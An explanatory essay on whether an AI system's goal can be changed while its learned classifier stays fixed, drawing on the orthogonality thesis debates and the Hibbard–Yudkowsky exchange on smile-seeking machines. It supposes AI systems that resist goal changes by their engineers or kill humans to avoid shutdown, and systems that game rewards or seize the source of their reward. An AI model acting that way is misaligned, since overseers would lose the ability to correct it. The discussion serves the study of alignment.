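# Can an AI system's goal be chosen independently of what it has learned to recognise?

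## What does it mean to keep a classifier and change the goal?

Many artificial intelligence systems learn to sort what they perceive into categories. A phone camera can find the faces in a picture and tell which of them are smiling. Systems that also act, such as those that steer a robot arm, play a game, or write and run code, need a goal as well, because recognising a smile doesn't determine whether to cause one, prevent one or ignore it. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, have argued for years over whether somebody could keep everything a machine has learned to recognise and give it a different goal, perhaps the opposite one. Designers would like to take a machine that is good at recognising what people call harm and tell it to avoid harm. If that works, somebody else may be able to tell the same machine to cause harm.

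The argument is easy to get lost in because, in ordinary talk about AI, people don't clearly distinguish between "goal", "reward" and "what the system understands". It helps to define these terms first.

### The parts of an acting system

A classifier is the part or function of a system that assigns inputs to categories, usually with a score. A smile classifier takes in a picture and outputs a number between 0 and 1, higher for pictures that look more like smiling faces. A neural network (a program made of many simple numerical units joined by adjustable connection strengths called weights) calculates that number last. It first forms a representation, the internal activity that encodes features of the input, such as the curve of a mouth or the creases at the corners of the eyes. A representation normally carries more detail than the final score.

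A goal is what a system's choices tend to bring about across varied situations. A pattern of choices that persists when circumstances change is better evidence of a goal than a single choice. Researchers dispute how far a trained network has a goal in this sense. Theorists usually write a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as it can. Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, holds that at the level of abstract algorithms one can treat any goal as equivalent to maximising some utility function. This makes a goal something a person can write on one line and edit, though it is more a convenience for theorists than a discovery about machines.

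To act on a utility function, an agent needs to predict what its actions will lead to. The part that makes these predictions is the world model. A planner searches the possible actions for the one whose predicted outcome has the highest utility. Many systems have no planner and instead use a policy, a learned mapping from situations to actions. In lecture slides, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2022) describes the simplest arrangement, in which a perception module extracts a representation of the world and a policy module computes an action from it "reactively", much like a reflex.

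Reward is the number that scores a system's behaviour during training, and people often confuse it with utility. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, an older text, distinguishes agents whose only goal is to maximise expected reward from agents whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs. A reward maximiser might seize control of whatever issues the reward, which would gain nothing for an agent that valued smiling people. Reward adjusts a network's weights only during training, however, and the finished network may pursue neither reward nor what the reward was supposed to encourage. Much of the later dispute is about this possibility.

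### Three rooms

Suppose an agent in a corridor can enter one of three rooms. A camera in each room feeds the agent's smile classifier, which gives the rooms scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. (Smiles have been a standard example in this literature since at least Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*.) The agent will enter whichever room has the highest utility, so its choice depends on how its utility function uses the scores.

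| Utility of a room | Room 1 (score 0.9) | Room 2 (score 0.5) | Room 3 (score 0.1) | The agent enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Room 1 |
| Minus the score | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Room 3 |
| Minus the distance between the score and 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | Room 2 |

The classifier works the same way in every row. An agent that seeks smiles, one that avoids them and one that prefers a moderate amount of smiling all identify the same room as having the most smiling. A fourth agent, whose utility function assigns zero to every room, would also identify that room but would then pick a door at random.

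The classifier gives each room x a score c(x), and a rule f turns scores into utilities. The agent picks the room with the highest f(c(x)). Since the three scores differ, a designer can assign any values to f(0.9), f(0.5) and f(0.1), and so give the agent any of the six possible orders of preference among the rooms without changing c. Goal reversal means making a system work against the outcome it formerly worked for while it keeps the same categories. Here, the designer can do this by putting a minus sign in front of f.

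The same arrangement works for causing smiles as well as finding them. Suppose an agent in Room 2 can tell a joke, start a quarrel or sit quietly. Its world model predicts how the room will look after each action, and the classifier scores the predictions at 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. The smile-seeker tells the joke, the agent with the opposite goal starts the quarrel, and the agent that prefers a score of 0.5 sits quietly. All three use the same classifier, world model and planner.

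### What the scores leave out

Now suppose the designer wants the agent to seek sincere smiles. In one room, a photographer has just asked everybody to say "cheese". In another, somebody has told a good joke. The classifier scores both rooms 0.9. Any rule f that the designer applies to the score will give both rooms the same value, f(0.9), so the agent will be indifferent between them. This is true whether f changes the sign, sets a threshold or follows a more complicated curve. The designer therefore cannot define the goal "seek sincere smiles" as a function of these scores.

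If sincere smiles scored a little higher on average, the designer could tell the agent to seek only scores above 0.95 and would get sincere smiles more often. But the agent would still be pursuing high scores, and it would choose a well-lit fake smile over a sincere one that scored lower because of bad light.

Perhaps the network's representation does encode the missing distinction, through the creases around the eyes that tend to go with real amusement, and the final score discards that detail. A designer could then build a second classifier on the same representation and write a goal over its output. This would be useful, but it would give the system a new category, so it would not be a case of changing only the goal. If the representation lacks the distinction too, the designer has nothing to build on. A designer who keeps the classifier fixed can therefore choose only goals that concern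 categories it recognises.

Writers on the subject have generally accepted a limit of this kind. *Superintelligence 9*, a summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists among his qualifications that simple agents may be unable to entertain some goals. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) expects that anyone who wants to give a trained system a new goal will have to write it in the system's "internal concept-language", and that some targets will be easier to express in it than others. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier than "human values".

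### Three claims that are easy to run together

When somebody says that an AI system's goal is independent of what it recognises, they may mean any of three things.

The possibility claim is that, for a given classifier and any goal about the categories it recognises, an agent with both could exist. The claim can be true even if no one knows how to build that agent, and it doesn't assume that the agent would be made from an existing machine. The best-known similar claim is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be.

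According to the replacement claim, the goal of an existing trained system can be changed while its classifier stays intact. This is stronger than the possibility claim, because a successful replacement would produce the kind of agent that the possibility claim describes, but such an agent could be possible even if there were no way to make one from an existing system. Wentworth's post proposes a way to do it, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". Given good enough interpretability tools (methods for reading what goes on inside a network), engineers would find the system's internal concept of what they want and its internal process for searching for plans, then rewire the search to aim at that concept. The proposal assumes that the network contains both, and Wentworth acknowledges that either assumption could fail.

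Other parts of an existing system may also depend on its goal. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with many shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win. It would be easy to change the target of the search to ending up with as many pawns as possible, but the shortcuts would no longer help, and the program's table of solved endgames would have to be recomputed. According to another comment in the same discussion, however, some shortcuts fit the environment and hardly depend on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a helpful guide in a maze wherever the exit is. How much of a system has to change along with its goal therefore depends on the system, and can't be inferred from the three-room agent, which has no shortcuts.

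The training claim is that training can reliably produce whichever goal the designers choose from those the system can represent. Showing that a goal can be replaced takes only one success, by any means, including direct edits to the weights by someone who knows exactly which ones to change. In training, designers score behaviour, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes the goal into the network directly. Suppose designers reward a network for entering the room with the most smiles, and in every training building that room also has the brightest lamp. A network that recognises both smiles and lamps can collect full reward by heading for the lamp, because the reward doesn't distinguish between the two goals. The training claim is true only if designers can reliably overcome problems like this.

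At this last step, "stronger" means "requires more", and one claim does not logically entail the other. A training method could conceivably install the chosen goal every time and leave it impossible to change afterwards. Still, people often use evidence for one claim to argue for another, which it usually doesn't support. For example, a proof that some agent could exist is little help in predicting what next month's training run will produce, and a training run that goes wrong does not show that the intended agent was impossible.

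Wentworth treats which goal people ought to choose as a separate question. A reliable method of installing goals would work just as well for bad goals.

### Systems with a separate goal and systems without one

The three-room agent is a factored system, whose world model, planner and goal are separate parts that an engineer can replace without changing the others. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system of roughly this kind that controls robot arms. An encoder with frozen weights turns camera pictures into a representation, and a world model with up to 8 billion weights predicts how that representation will change after a given arm movement. To set a goal, an operator supplies a photograph of the finished task, which the encoder also turns into a representation. The planner uses the world model to test many sequences of movements and picks the one whose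 predicted end state is closest to the goal. On a real arm, the largest version succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object, 50% at lifting one and 27% at picking one up and placing it elsewhere. To switch tasks, the researchers changed the photograph and kept the encoder and world model the same.

The goal can even change during a run. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which describes a predecessor of RoboJEPA, the robot's goal for the first 4 time-steps is a picture of the object in its grip. For the next 10 it is a picture of the object near its destination, and for the last 4 it is a picture of the object in place. As with the three rooms, if the encoder gives two end states the same representation, no picture can direct the arm to one rather than the other.

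In a single network trained end to end, by contrast, training adjusts everything between the input images and the output movements at once, and no component is labelled as the goal. Such a network may still accept instructions. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a robot policy that takes its goal as written text. It succeeded in 53% of attempts at picking up and placing an object, but in none of its attempts at "lift". The researchers suspect that the word "lift" was rare in its training data. An arm can hardly pick up and place an object without lifting it, so probably the network could produce the movement but the instruction didn't trigger it. The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the two kinds of system, because the systems were trained differently and received their goals in different forms. The operator of a text-driven policy can change the instruction at will,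 but the network had to learn what each instruction means for its movements, and it may have learned some of them badly.

Engineers build both kinds, partly because factored systems tend to need more computation per decision. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a gradual shift among makers of self-driving vehicles from early end-to-end designs towards modular ones, but it also proposes a modular design, so it is not a neutral source.

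Even in a system designed with separate modules, perception can depend on the goal. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) proposes a machine with six modules, including perception, a world model, a "cost" module that expresses what the machine should avoid, and a configurator that primes perception to extract whatever is relevant to the current task. Changing the task may therefore change the machine's perception as well. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) describes a stronger dependence. Classical control engineering solves perception and action as nearly independent problems, but active inference, a theory of how brains and other agents work, treats them as a single process. The agent's estimates of the world depend on its current goal, and it can't act at all unless its perception is somewhat inaccurate.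 An engineer might be unable to change such an agent's goal while keeping its classifier the same.

*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to find a goal inside a small end-to-end network, with about 5 million weights, that had learned to play Craftax, a simplified game similar to Minecraft. The experimenters trained probes (simple detectors that read a network's internal activity) to predict which goal the network was pursuing at each moment. The probes did well, but so did probes that read only the state of the game, which often makes the sensible next move obvious. The experimenters therefore had no evidence that the network's activity encoded a goal. Changing that activity along the directions the probes had identified also did not make the network pursue a new goal.

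Changing the weights worked better. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the network (trained them further) on different rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows. They then transplanted the most-changed weights, between 500 and 50,000 of them, into the original network, which then did as well at the new task as the fine-tuned copy. They tentatively interpret this to mean that the network has sets of weights tied to particular goals from its training, and no common place where an arbitrary goal could be inserted. This is one small network, and a simple probe like this could miss a goal that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

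A network may use the same weights for recognition and choice, so "keeping the classifier" needs a definition. Anyone who alters those weights to change the goal has to test afterwards whether the network still sorts the same inputs in the same way.

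## Does the orthogonality thesis show that it can be done?

People most often cite the orthogonality thesis to show that an AI system's goal doesn't depend on what it knows. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard wording: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. In Bostrom's view, nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, so there could be a superintelligent agent whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

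This wording doesn't mention classifiers. Two agents can be equally intelligent and still sort faces differently, so the thesis could be true even if every capable agent that hated smiles had different categories from every capable agent that sought them. The possibility claim is about one given classifier, so the thesis alone doesn't support it, but some of the arguments for the thesis do apply to a fixed classifier.

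### The weak and the strong form

Yudkowsky distinguishes two versions of the thesis in *Orthogonality Thesis*. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, meaning one that someone could work out how to achieve, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, and that pursuing the goal for its own sake takes no more thinking than achieving it for any other reason.

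He illustrates this with aliens who visit and pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make paperclips, and they would still remember to harvest food and eat it. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way. There are some goals that people couldn't work out how to achieve at any price, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

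A comedian who earns a fee for every smile and a saboteur who earns one for every frown need much the same knowledge of faces, jokes and insults. *Orthogonality*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that if one mind can calculate how to make tiny titanium cubes for payment, another could have those calculations "hooked right into the action system". This comes close to the possibility claim, since both minds make the same calculations and differ only in what the calculations control. A goal and its opposite can still differ in difficulty, as keeping a jigsaw unsolved takes far less skill than solving it.

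Even some people who worry about AI risk doubt the strong form. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an older copy of Yudkowsky's text, includes an exchange with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks 99% confidence in the thesis is far too high. He is willing to call a looser version "very likely", in which an agent with the chosen goal need only be half as efficient as other agents. He also thinks human values are more likely to be an exception than paperclips are. He takes seriously the possibility, though he doesn't think it the most likely one, that only some goals stay stable in powerful agents that modify themselves. These might be only the goals defined directly on the agent's sensory input. Such an agent could pursue a high score from its smile camera, but perhaps not the happiness of the people in front of it.

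### What the thesis owes to Hume

The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A guest may know that a joke would make the room smile, but she won't tell it for that reason unless she wants people to smile. Hume even concluded that letting the whole world perish to avoid a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. If he was right, learning more facts will never give an agent a new final goal. That would answer the objection to the orthogonality thesis that a sufficiently intelligent agent would form moral beliefs and be motivated by them.

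Philosophers still argue about Hume's theory, and Bostrom claims only that the thesis draws support from it. Even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them. Another might become extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. Or somebody might build a system so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires. Bostrom doesn't show that any such agent is coming, but his claim is about what could exist, so he needs only one of the three to be possible. The first possibility is the hardest to dismiss, since people often act against their moral beliefs.

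One objection is that arguments like this prove too much. If minds vary so widely that some want paperclips, then presumably some believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and those would be bad at engineering. In the Arbital text, Yudkowsky accepts that this counts against the argument from variety alone. He replies that an agent's ranking of outcomes doesn't describe anything in the material world, so one can change the ranking, unlike the arithmetic, without making the agent's predictions about matter any worse. This part of the Humean case matters most for a fixed classifier, because a smile score can be equally accurate whatever the agent does with it.

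### Armstrong's argument, step by step

Armstrong gives a longer defence in *General purpose intelligence*, starting with idealised agents such as AIXI. AIXI is a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run. It chooses actions to maximise whatever reward signal it is given.

The textbook formula for a rational agent shows why. The agent gives each action a the value

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

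where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of o after action a, and U(o) is the utility of o. It then takes the action with the highest value. The world model supplies P and the designer supplies U. Suppose that U(o) = f(c(o)), where c is the smile classifier and f is the rule that turns scores into utilities, as in the three rooms. Putting a minus sign in front of f turns every EU(a) into −EU(a), so the action that came first now comes last, while P and c stay exactly as they were.

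This first step covers only goals that a reward signal can measure. Yudkowsky points out that it would be hard to modify a computable variant of AIXI to pursue the goal of making diamonds, because its design allows only goals about its own sensory data.

AIXI can't exist, so Armstrong asks the reader to imagine a similar agent that has to design a smaller AI that could run in the real universe and serve the same goal. If the imagined agent could succeed, then a capable real-world agent with that goal can exist.

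According to Armstrong, anyone who denies the thesis must believe that for some goal G, no efficient real-world algorithm could have that goal. They must also believe that a designer with unlimited intelligence would fail to make one, as would any alien society, or a human society with a million years and huge resources. On this view, neither reinforcement learning (training by reward) nor evolution could produce one. A rich and highly motivated human society could not even achieve G by its own efforts, because Armstrong counts a society as an algorithm too. He finds these claims extraordinarily hard to believe.

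As Armstrong acknowledges, every item on the list follows from the first, so the others don't add independent evidence. They show opponents how much their position commits them to. In an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he describes a similarly modest aim, which is to get people who assume that a smart AI would work out the right morality to argue for that assumption. He also needs only one method that works, however slow or exotic, to refute the claim that no method would ever work for G, so he could win this argument without giving engineers anything they could use.

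Armstrong begins his discussion of machines that people might build with factored systems, in which the utility function is a separate part. He calls the thesis "trivially true" for these because programmers can swap that part. He adds that neural networks, evolved programs and humans have no such part, so he looks for other ways to give an AI a goal G. In one, a simple routine measures progress towards G and is set to erase the rest of the AI if there is too little. The AI keeps its intelligence and its old final goal of staying in existence, and it works towards G to avoid being erased.

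Another argument uses an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the Oracle what each available action would lead to, then choose the action that best achieves G. The same Oracle could serve both an agent that seeks smiles and one that prevents them, provided the Oracle has no goal of its own that affects its answers.

Armstrong comes closest to goal reversal with the anti-agent, whose single goal is to thwart the plans and goals of one other agent. He compares it to a vengeful person who despoils a dead enemy's country because the enemy would have hated it. If an agent cares only about maximising U, an anti-agent that minimises U has exactly the reverse goal. The anti-agent must be able to tell which outcomes the other agent would like, so it needs the same categories or a good model of them. Thwarting a plan is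 slightly different from reversing a goal, because an anti-agent could stop the smile-seeker by locking it out of Room 1 while the people inside kept smiling.

The anti-agent is also a second agent. Armstrong proposes it to widen the range of goals that people could build into AIs, and doesn't describe turning an agent into its own opponent.

His version of the thesis has exceptions, and he says the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent that wanted to be much less efficient wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Other goals are too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years for the agent to check. He excludes both kinds, but neither exclusion rules out a goal about smiles.

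He also declines to claim that goals and intelligence vary freely "in any dynamical sense". His thesis is about which combinations are possible, and leaves aside how an agent might move from one to another. (Jessica Taylor's later obliqueness thesis, that goals and beliefs don't separate cleanly, is partly about such movement.)

### Which kind of intelligence?

Bostrom's defence depends on a narrow meaning of "intelligence". He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be superb at planning even if Parfit is right. He treats morality the same way. Even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent might lack whatever faculty full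 understanding requires and still be excellent at achieving its goals.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this narrow meaning undermines the argument that the thesis is usually used to support. They reconstruct that argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. They say the first premise concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach whatever goal one has. They think both premises are true when read this way, but that the argument is invalid because "intelligence" changes meaning between them.

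Müller and Cannon don't think the argument for AI risk can be repaired by taking "intelligence" to mean general intelligence throughout, because humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, and an intellect that far exceeds ours should be able to as well. To show the difficulty with instrumental intelligence, they imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program. Writers on AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they apparently don't expect it to realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it should realise the first two things but not the others.

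Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program can consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. But if "utility" means the number of Go games it wins, killing everyone has zero utility when the number of wins stays the same. The claim that killing everyone has negative utility is then false by the program's own standard, and a very intelligent program would reject it as it would any other false claim.

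He treats reflection on goals similarly. An agent that maximises paperclips can ask whether it should preserve ecosystems instead, but the only standard it has for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. By that standard it will normally keep its goal, though it would change it if doing so led to more paperclips. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it could find unless the agent adopted ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offer to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it did.

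This reply works for an agent that has one fixed final goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent AI couldn't rise above such a narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclip production had never been its goal; its real goal had been to make paperclips until something worthier came along. His answer is consistent, but it makes the stability of final goals partly a matter of definition, and one can't use it to predict whether a particular machine will change what it pursues. Häggström leaves open whether humans have final goals, and leaves some questions about objective moral truths unsettled.

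The dispute also matters less for a fixed classifier than for arguments about human extinction. Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence, which is the only kind of intelligence the smile-seeking agent and its opposite need.

### Does moral understanding come with intelligence?

A related objection is that an agent can't become generally intelligent without becoming moral. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses a version by the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that people learn to respond to the moral and non-moral features of a situation together, and that neither ability develops fully without the other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence.

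Dung answers that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence could explain what one ought to do better than anyone ever has, write excellent ethics papers, and still not care about doing it. In the terms of the three rooms, it would have a first-rate classifier for wrongness, but its utility function would not depend on the classifier's score. This is a good answer to somebody who thinks such an agent is impossible. But as Dung recognises, Railton's argument suggests the weaker claim that highly intelligent systems will be moral by default, which a possible exception doesn't refute.

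One can also argue on purely philosophical grounds that a superintelligence must be moral. The premises are that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism). None of these premises is eccentric, and in a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism.

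Dung replies with the example of an amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who knows the subject thoroughly but is unmoved by it. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist but deny that they make genuine moral judgements. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong but kept killing people to make paperclips, an internalist would therefore conclude that it didn't mean what it said. *Against Coercion* (2026) has the same weakness. It argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whatever its designers want. But an AI that recognised those values and ignored them would presumably not count as a genuine moral agent.

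More recent critics appeal to language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests AI systems on moral decisions from science fiction, presents its results as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, arguing that systems naturally gain common sense as they approach general intelligence. The results are encouraging, but they come from systems that learned in particular ways, while Bostrom's thesis is about which systems could exist at all. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses similar evidence to argue more carefully that language models are less prone to exploit badly specified goals because they understand morality well, though their goals may still misgeneralise to some degree in new environments.

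Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb human values along with knowledge, and that these values let them concentrate on what is relevant. An intelligence without values would face the frame problem, because it would have far too many possible consequences to check for any physical computer to evaluate a realistic utility function. This is a fair objection to writing down one complete formula for everything that matters. It doesn't show that the values have to be humane, because an agent that wanted titanium cubes could learn what is relevant to cubes. Heylighen also says that language models take their goals from their users' prompts. If so, the same model can help one user cheer up a room and another spoil a party, so its goal seems changeable rather than fixed.

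Dung finds some support for orthogonality in current AI practice. Researchers can train a system to excel at more or less any reward function, provided the rewards aren't too sparse, and game-playing agents have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever. He infers that the reward function seems to determine the system's final goal. This inference is hasty, since reward need not become a network's goal, but the examples show that training can attach great skill to a silly objective. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks under any reward function. If it couldn't, its abilities would limit its goals.

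### From possible agents to actual machines

Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, criticises people who worry about AI for switching between different readings of the thesis. One reading is that almost any motivation could in theory go with high intelligence. Another is that there is a substantial chance of an unfriendly AI. The most extreme is that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, so that a friendly AI is extremely unlikely. Cooper calls this a "motte and bailey", meaning that people advance a strong claim but retreat to a weaker one when challenged. In Cooper's poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and motivation have little or no relationship. When Cooper reworded the poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These numbers are too small to show how common the confusion is, but the wording evidently affected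 the answers.

Even if an agent with any chosen goal could exist, engineers may not be able to give such a goal to the machine they have. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. Armstrong says that his results don't "prove" the thesis even for the agents that people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. The Arbital text lists as a separate claim that at least one practical way of developing advanced AI leaves the choice of goal free.

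The claim that an AI system's goal can be chosen independently of what it has learned to recognise is well supported for agents of modest ability. The three-room example supports it better than the orthogonality thesis does, because the example holds the classifier fixed. Christiano's doubts concern powerful agents that examine and modify themselves. For them, the claim is plausible but unproved.

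The replacement claim needs something else, because a network trained end to end may have no separate place for a new goal. Armstrong's threat and his Oracle avoid this problem by adding machinery outside the original system, so they don't show how to change the goal inside it.

The orthogonality thesis supports the training claim even less, because the same reward may fit several goals, as it did with the smiles and the lamps. Competition between AI systems might also favour some goals over others.

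One argument for the thesis also gives a reason to expect that an AI system's goal could be hard to replace. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. Gandhi refuses because he can foresee the murders. A capable paperclip maximiser would refuse to become kinder for a similar reason, and if it could, it would presumably stop its engineers from changing it too. A robot arm that takes its goal from a photograph doesn't predict what would follow from a new goal, so it doesn't resist when its operator gives it one.

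## Are the categories a system recognises free of values?

The agent in the three rooms came with an already trained smile classifier. Training one usually starts with people labelling pictures as smiles or not. If they decide what counts as a smile according to what they want the machine to do, their values are in the classifier before anyone gives the machine a goal. Putting a minus sign in front of the goal would then reverse what the machine seeks but leave those values unchanged. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, and Yudkowsky argued about this in the 2000s, after Hibbard proposed building machines that love people.

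### Hibbard's loving machines

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) doubted that laws, such as Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being, could make intelligent machines safe. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligence would search them for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones as values, so that human happiness would reinforce the behaviour that led to it. The machines could also learn to predict people's future happiness and use those predictions to reinforce behaviour.

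This is roughly the smile-seeking agent on a large scale. Hibbard did see a danger in reducing the goal to a single number. A machine that maximised average happiness might learn that the average rises when unhappy people die. He recommended a mother's love as a model, because a mother values each child and puts her energy where it is needed.

In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. A superintelligence could presumably make these far more easily than it could make people happy, and a classifier trained on smiling faces might score them just as highly.

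Hibbard objected strongly in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), an email to several mailing lists. He said that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will recognise human expressions more accurately than any living person and "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular smileys. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory, since they require a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. He also pointed out that reinforcement learning separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and that Yudkowsky makes the same separation. Neither man doubted that a designer could attach a goal to a learned classifier, but they disagreed about what the machine would then pursue.

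### Telling things apart and sorting them

Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smiling person. Any computer can do that, because the two pictures have different pixels. *Re: Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), his second reply to Hibbard, distinguishes this from sorting new pictures into smiles and non-smiles in the way the designer hopes. Sorting them that way requires information that isn't in the pixels, namely where someone wants the line between the two categories to go.

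*Magical Categories* illustrates this with a story about the US Army, which Yudkowsky says may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network then correctly sorted all of another 100 photographs they had kept back, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

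Yudkowsky reverses the story to show that people tend to measure a machine's stupidity by how far its behaviour is from what they wanted. Suppose the researchers had wanted a detector of cloudy days, used the same photographs and labels with a slightly different learning method, and got a network that recognised tanks. They would have thought that network stupid too. He adds that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake, given the same examples. That is too confident, since a bigger network may generalise differently from a small one, but nothing in the photographs guarantees that it would generalise as the army hoped.

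The smile case has the same structure. Suppose the training pictures consist of three smiles, labelled "yes", and an assortment of frowns, cats, boats and cars, labelled "no". The rule "a human being is smiling" fits all these labels, and so does "something in the picture has the shape of a smile". Only the second rule would label a picture of a molecular smiley face "yes".

A great many other rules also fit. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2^65,536 possible pictures. A rule for sorting them has to answer yes or no for each one, which makes 2^N possible rules. After people have labelled m different pictures, every remaining picture could still be a yes or a no, so 2^(N−m) rules fit all the labels. The labels alone therefore can't single out one rule, and the learner also needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some rules to others before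 it has seen any examples.

This calculation shows that the bias matters, but not that it will be bad. No one uses a learning method that picks at random from the 2^(N−m) remaining rules, and a method that strongly prefers the rules people use may need few examples. Later critics of the essay say that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about this. One of them asked a language model about the molecular smileys, and it answered correctly. The test is weaker evidence than it seems, because people had discussed that example online for years and the model had probably been trained on some of those discussions. Still, it is hard to maintain that learning systems generally classify such cases in ways that would astonish us.

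### Whose line is it?

*Magical Categories* also argues that what people count as a smile depends on their purposes, and so on their values. Hibbard finds it obvious that a molecular smiley isn't a smile, and Yudkowsky thinks this is because Hibbard has in mind what he wants the machine to do. Someone classifying paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint. A designer who says "just train it to recognise smiles" hasn't said which purpose the the category should serve.

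People must make a moral decision before they can label some new cases. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a moral dispute. A machine trained on any number of labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not have learned whether switching off her life support was murder. No one in ancient Greece was in her condition, so the considerations that matter in her case did not affect how anyone labelled the pictures.

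Hibbard had a partial answer. By 2006 he had given up hard-wired recognition, and his email describes a replacement he first published in 2004. One process would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and the people it currently recognised would reinforce it by agreeing with its judgements. Another would learn how to behave, with happiness as the reward. People could give their views on new kinds of cases as they came up. This improves on a classifier that stops learning before the world changes.

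Yudkowsky thought it had the same flaw, because the machine now has to recognise agreement. It might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular speakers saying "Yes! Good job!" In his first reply, *Re: Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), he had also argued that corrections would come too late. A young AI can't make molecular smileys, so nobody has reason to tell it that they don't count. Once it can make them, the smileys will vastly outnumber the people frowning at it. This argument depends on the machine becoming powerful before anyone asks it about such cases. Today, designers can describe outlandish cases to a language model long before it could bring them about, though only the cases they think of.

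Yudkowsky thought the original proposal would fail even if the classifier classified every human face as Hibbard would. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so the proposal would appear to work. A superintelligence, however, could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. The classifier would still be identifying smiles correctly, but the machine would be pursuing smiles rather than the happiness Hibbard wanted. The photographer's room full of people saying "cheese" is a milder case of the same problem.

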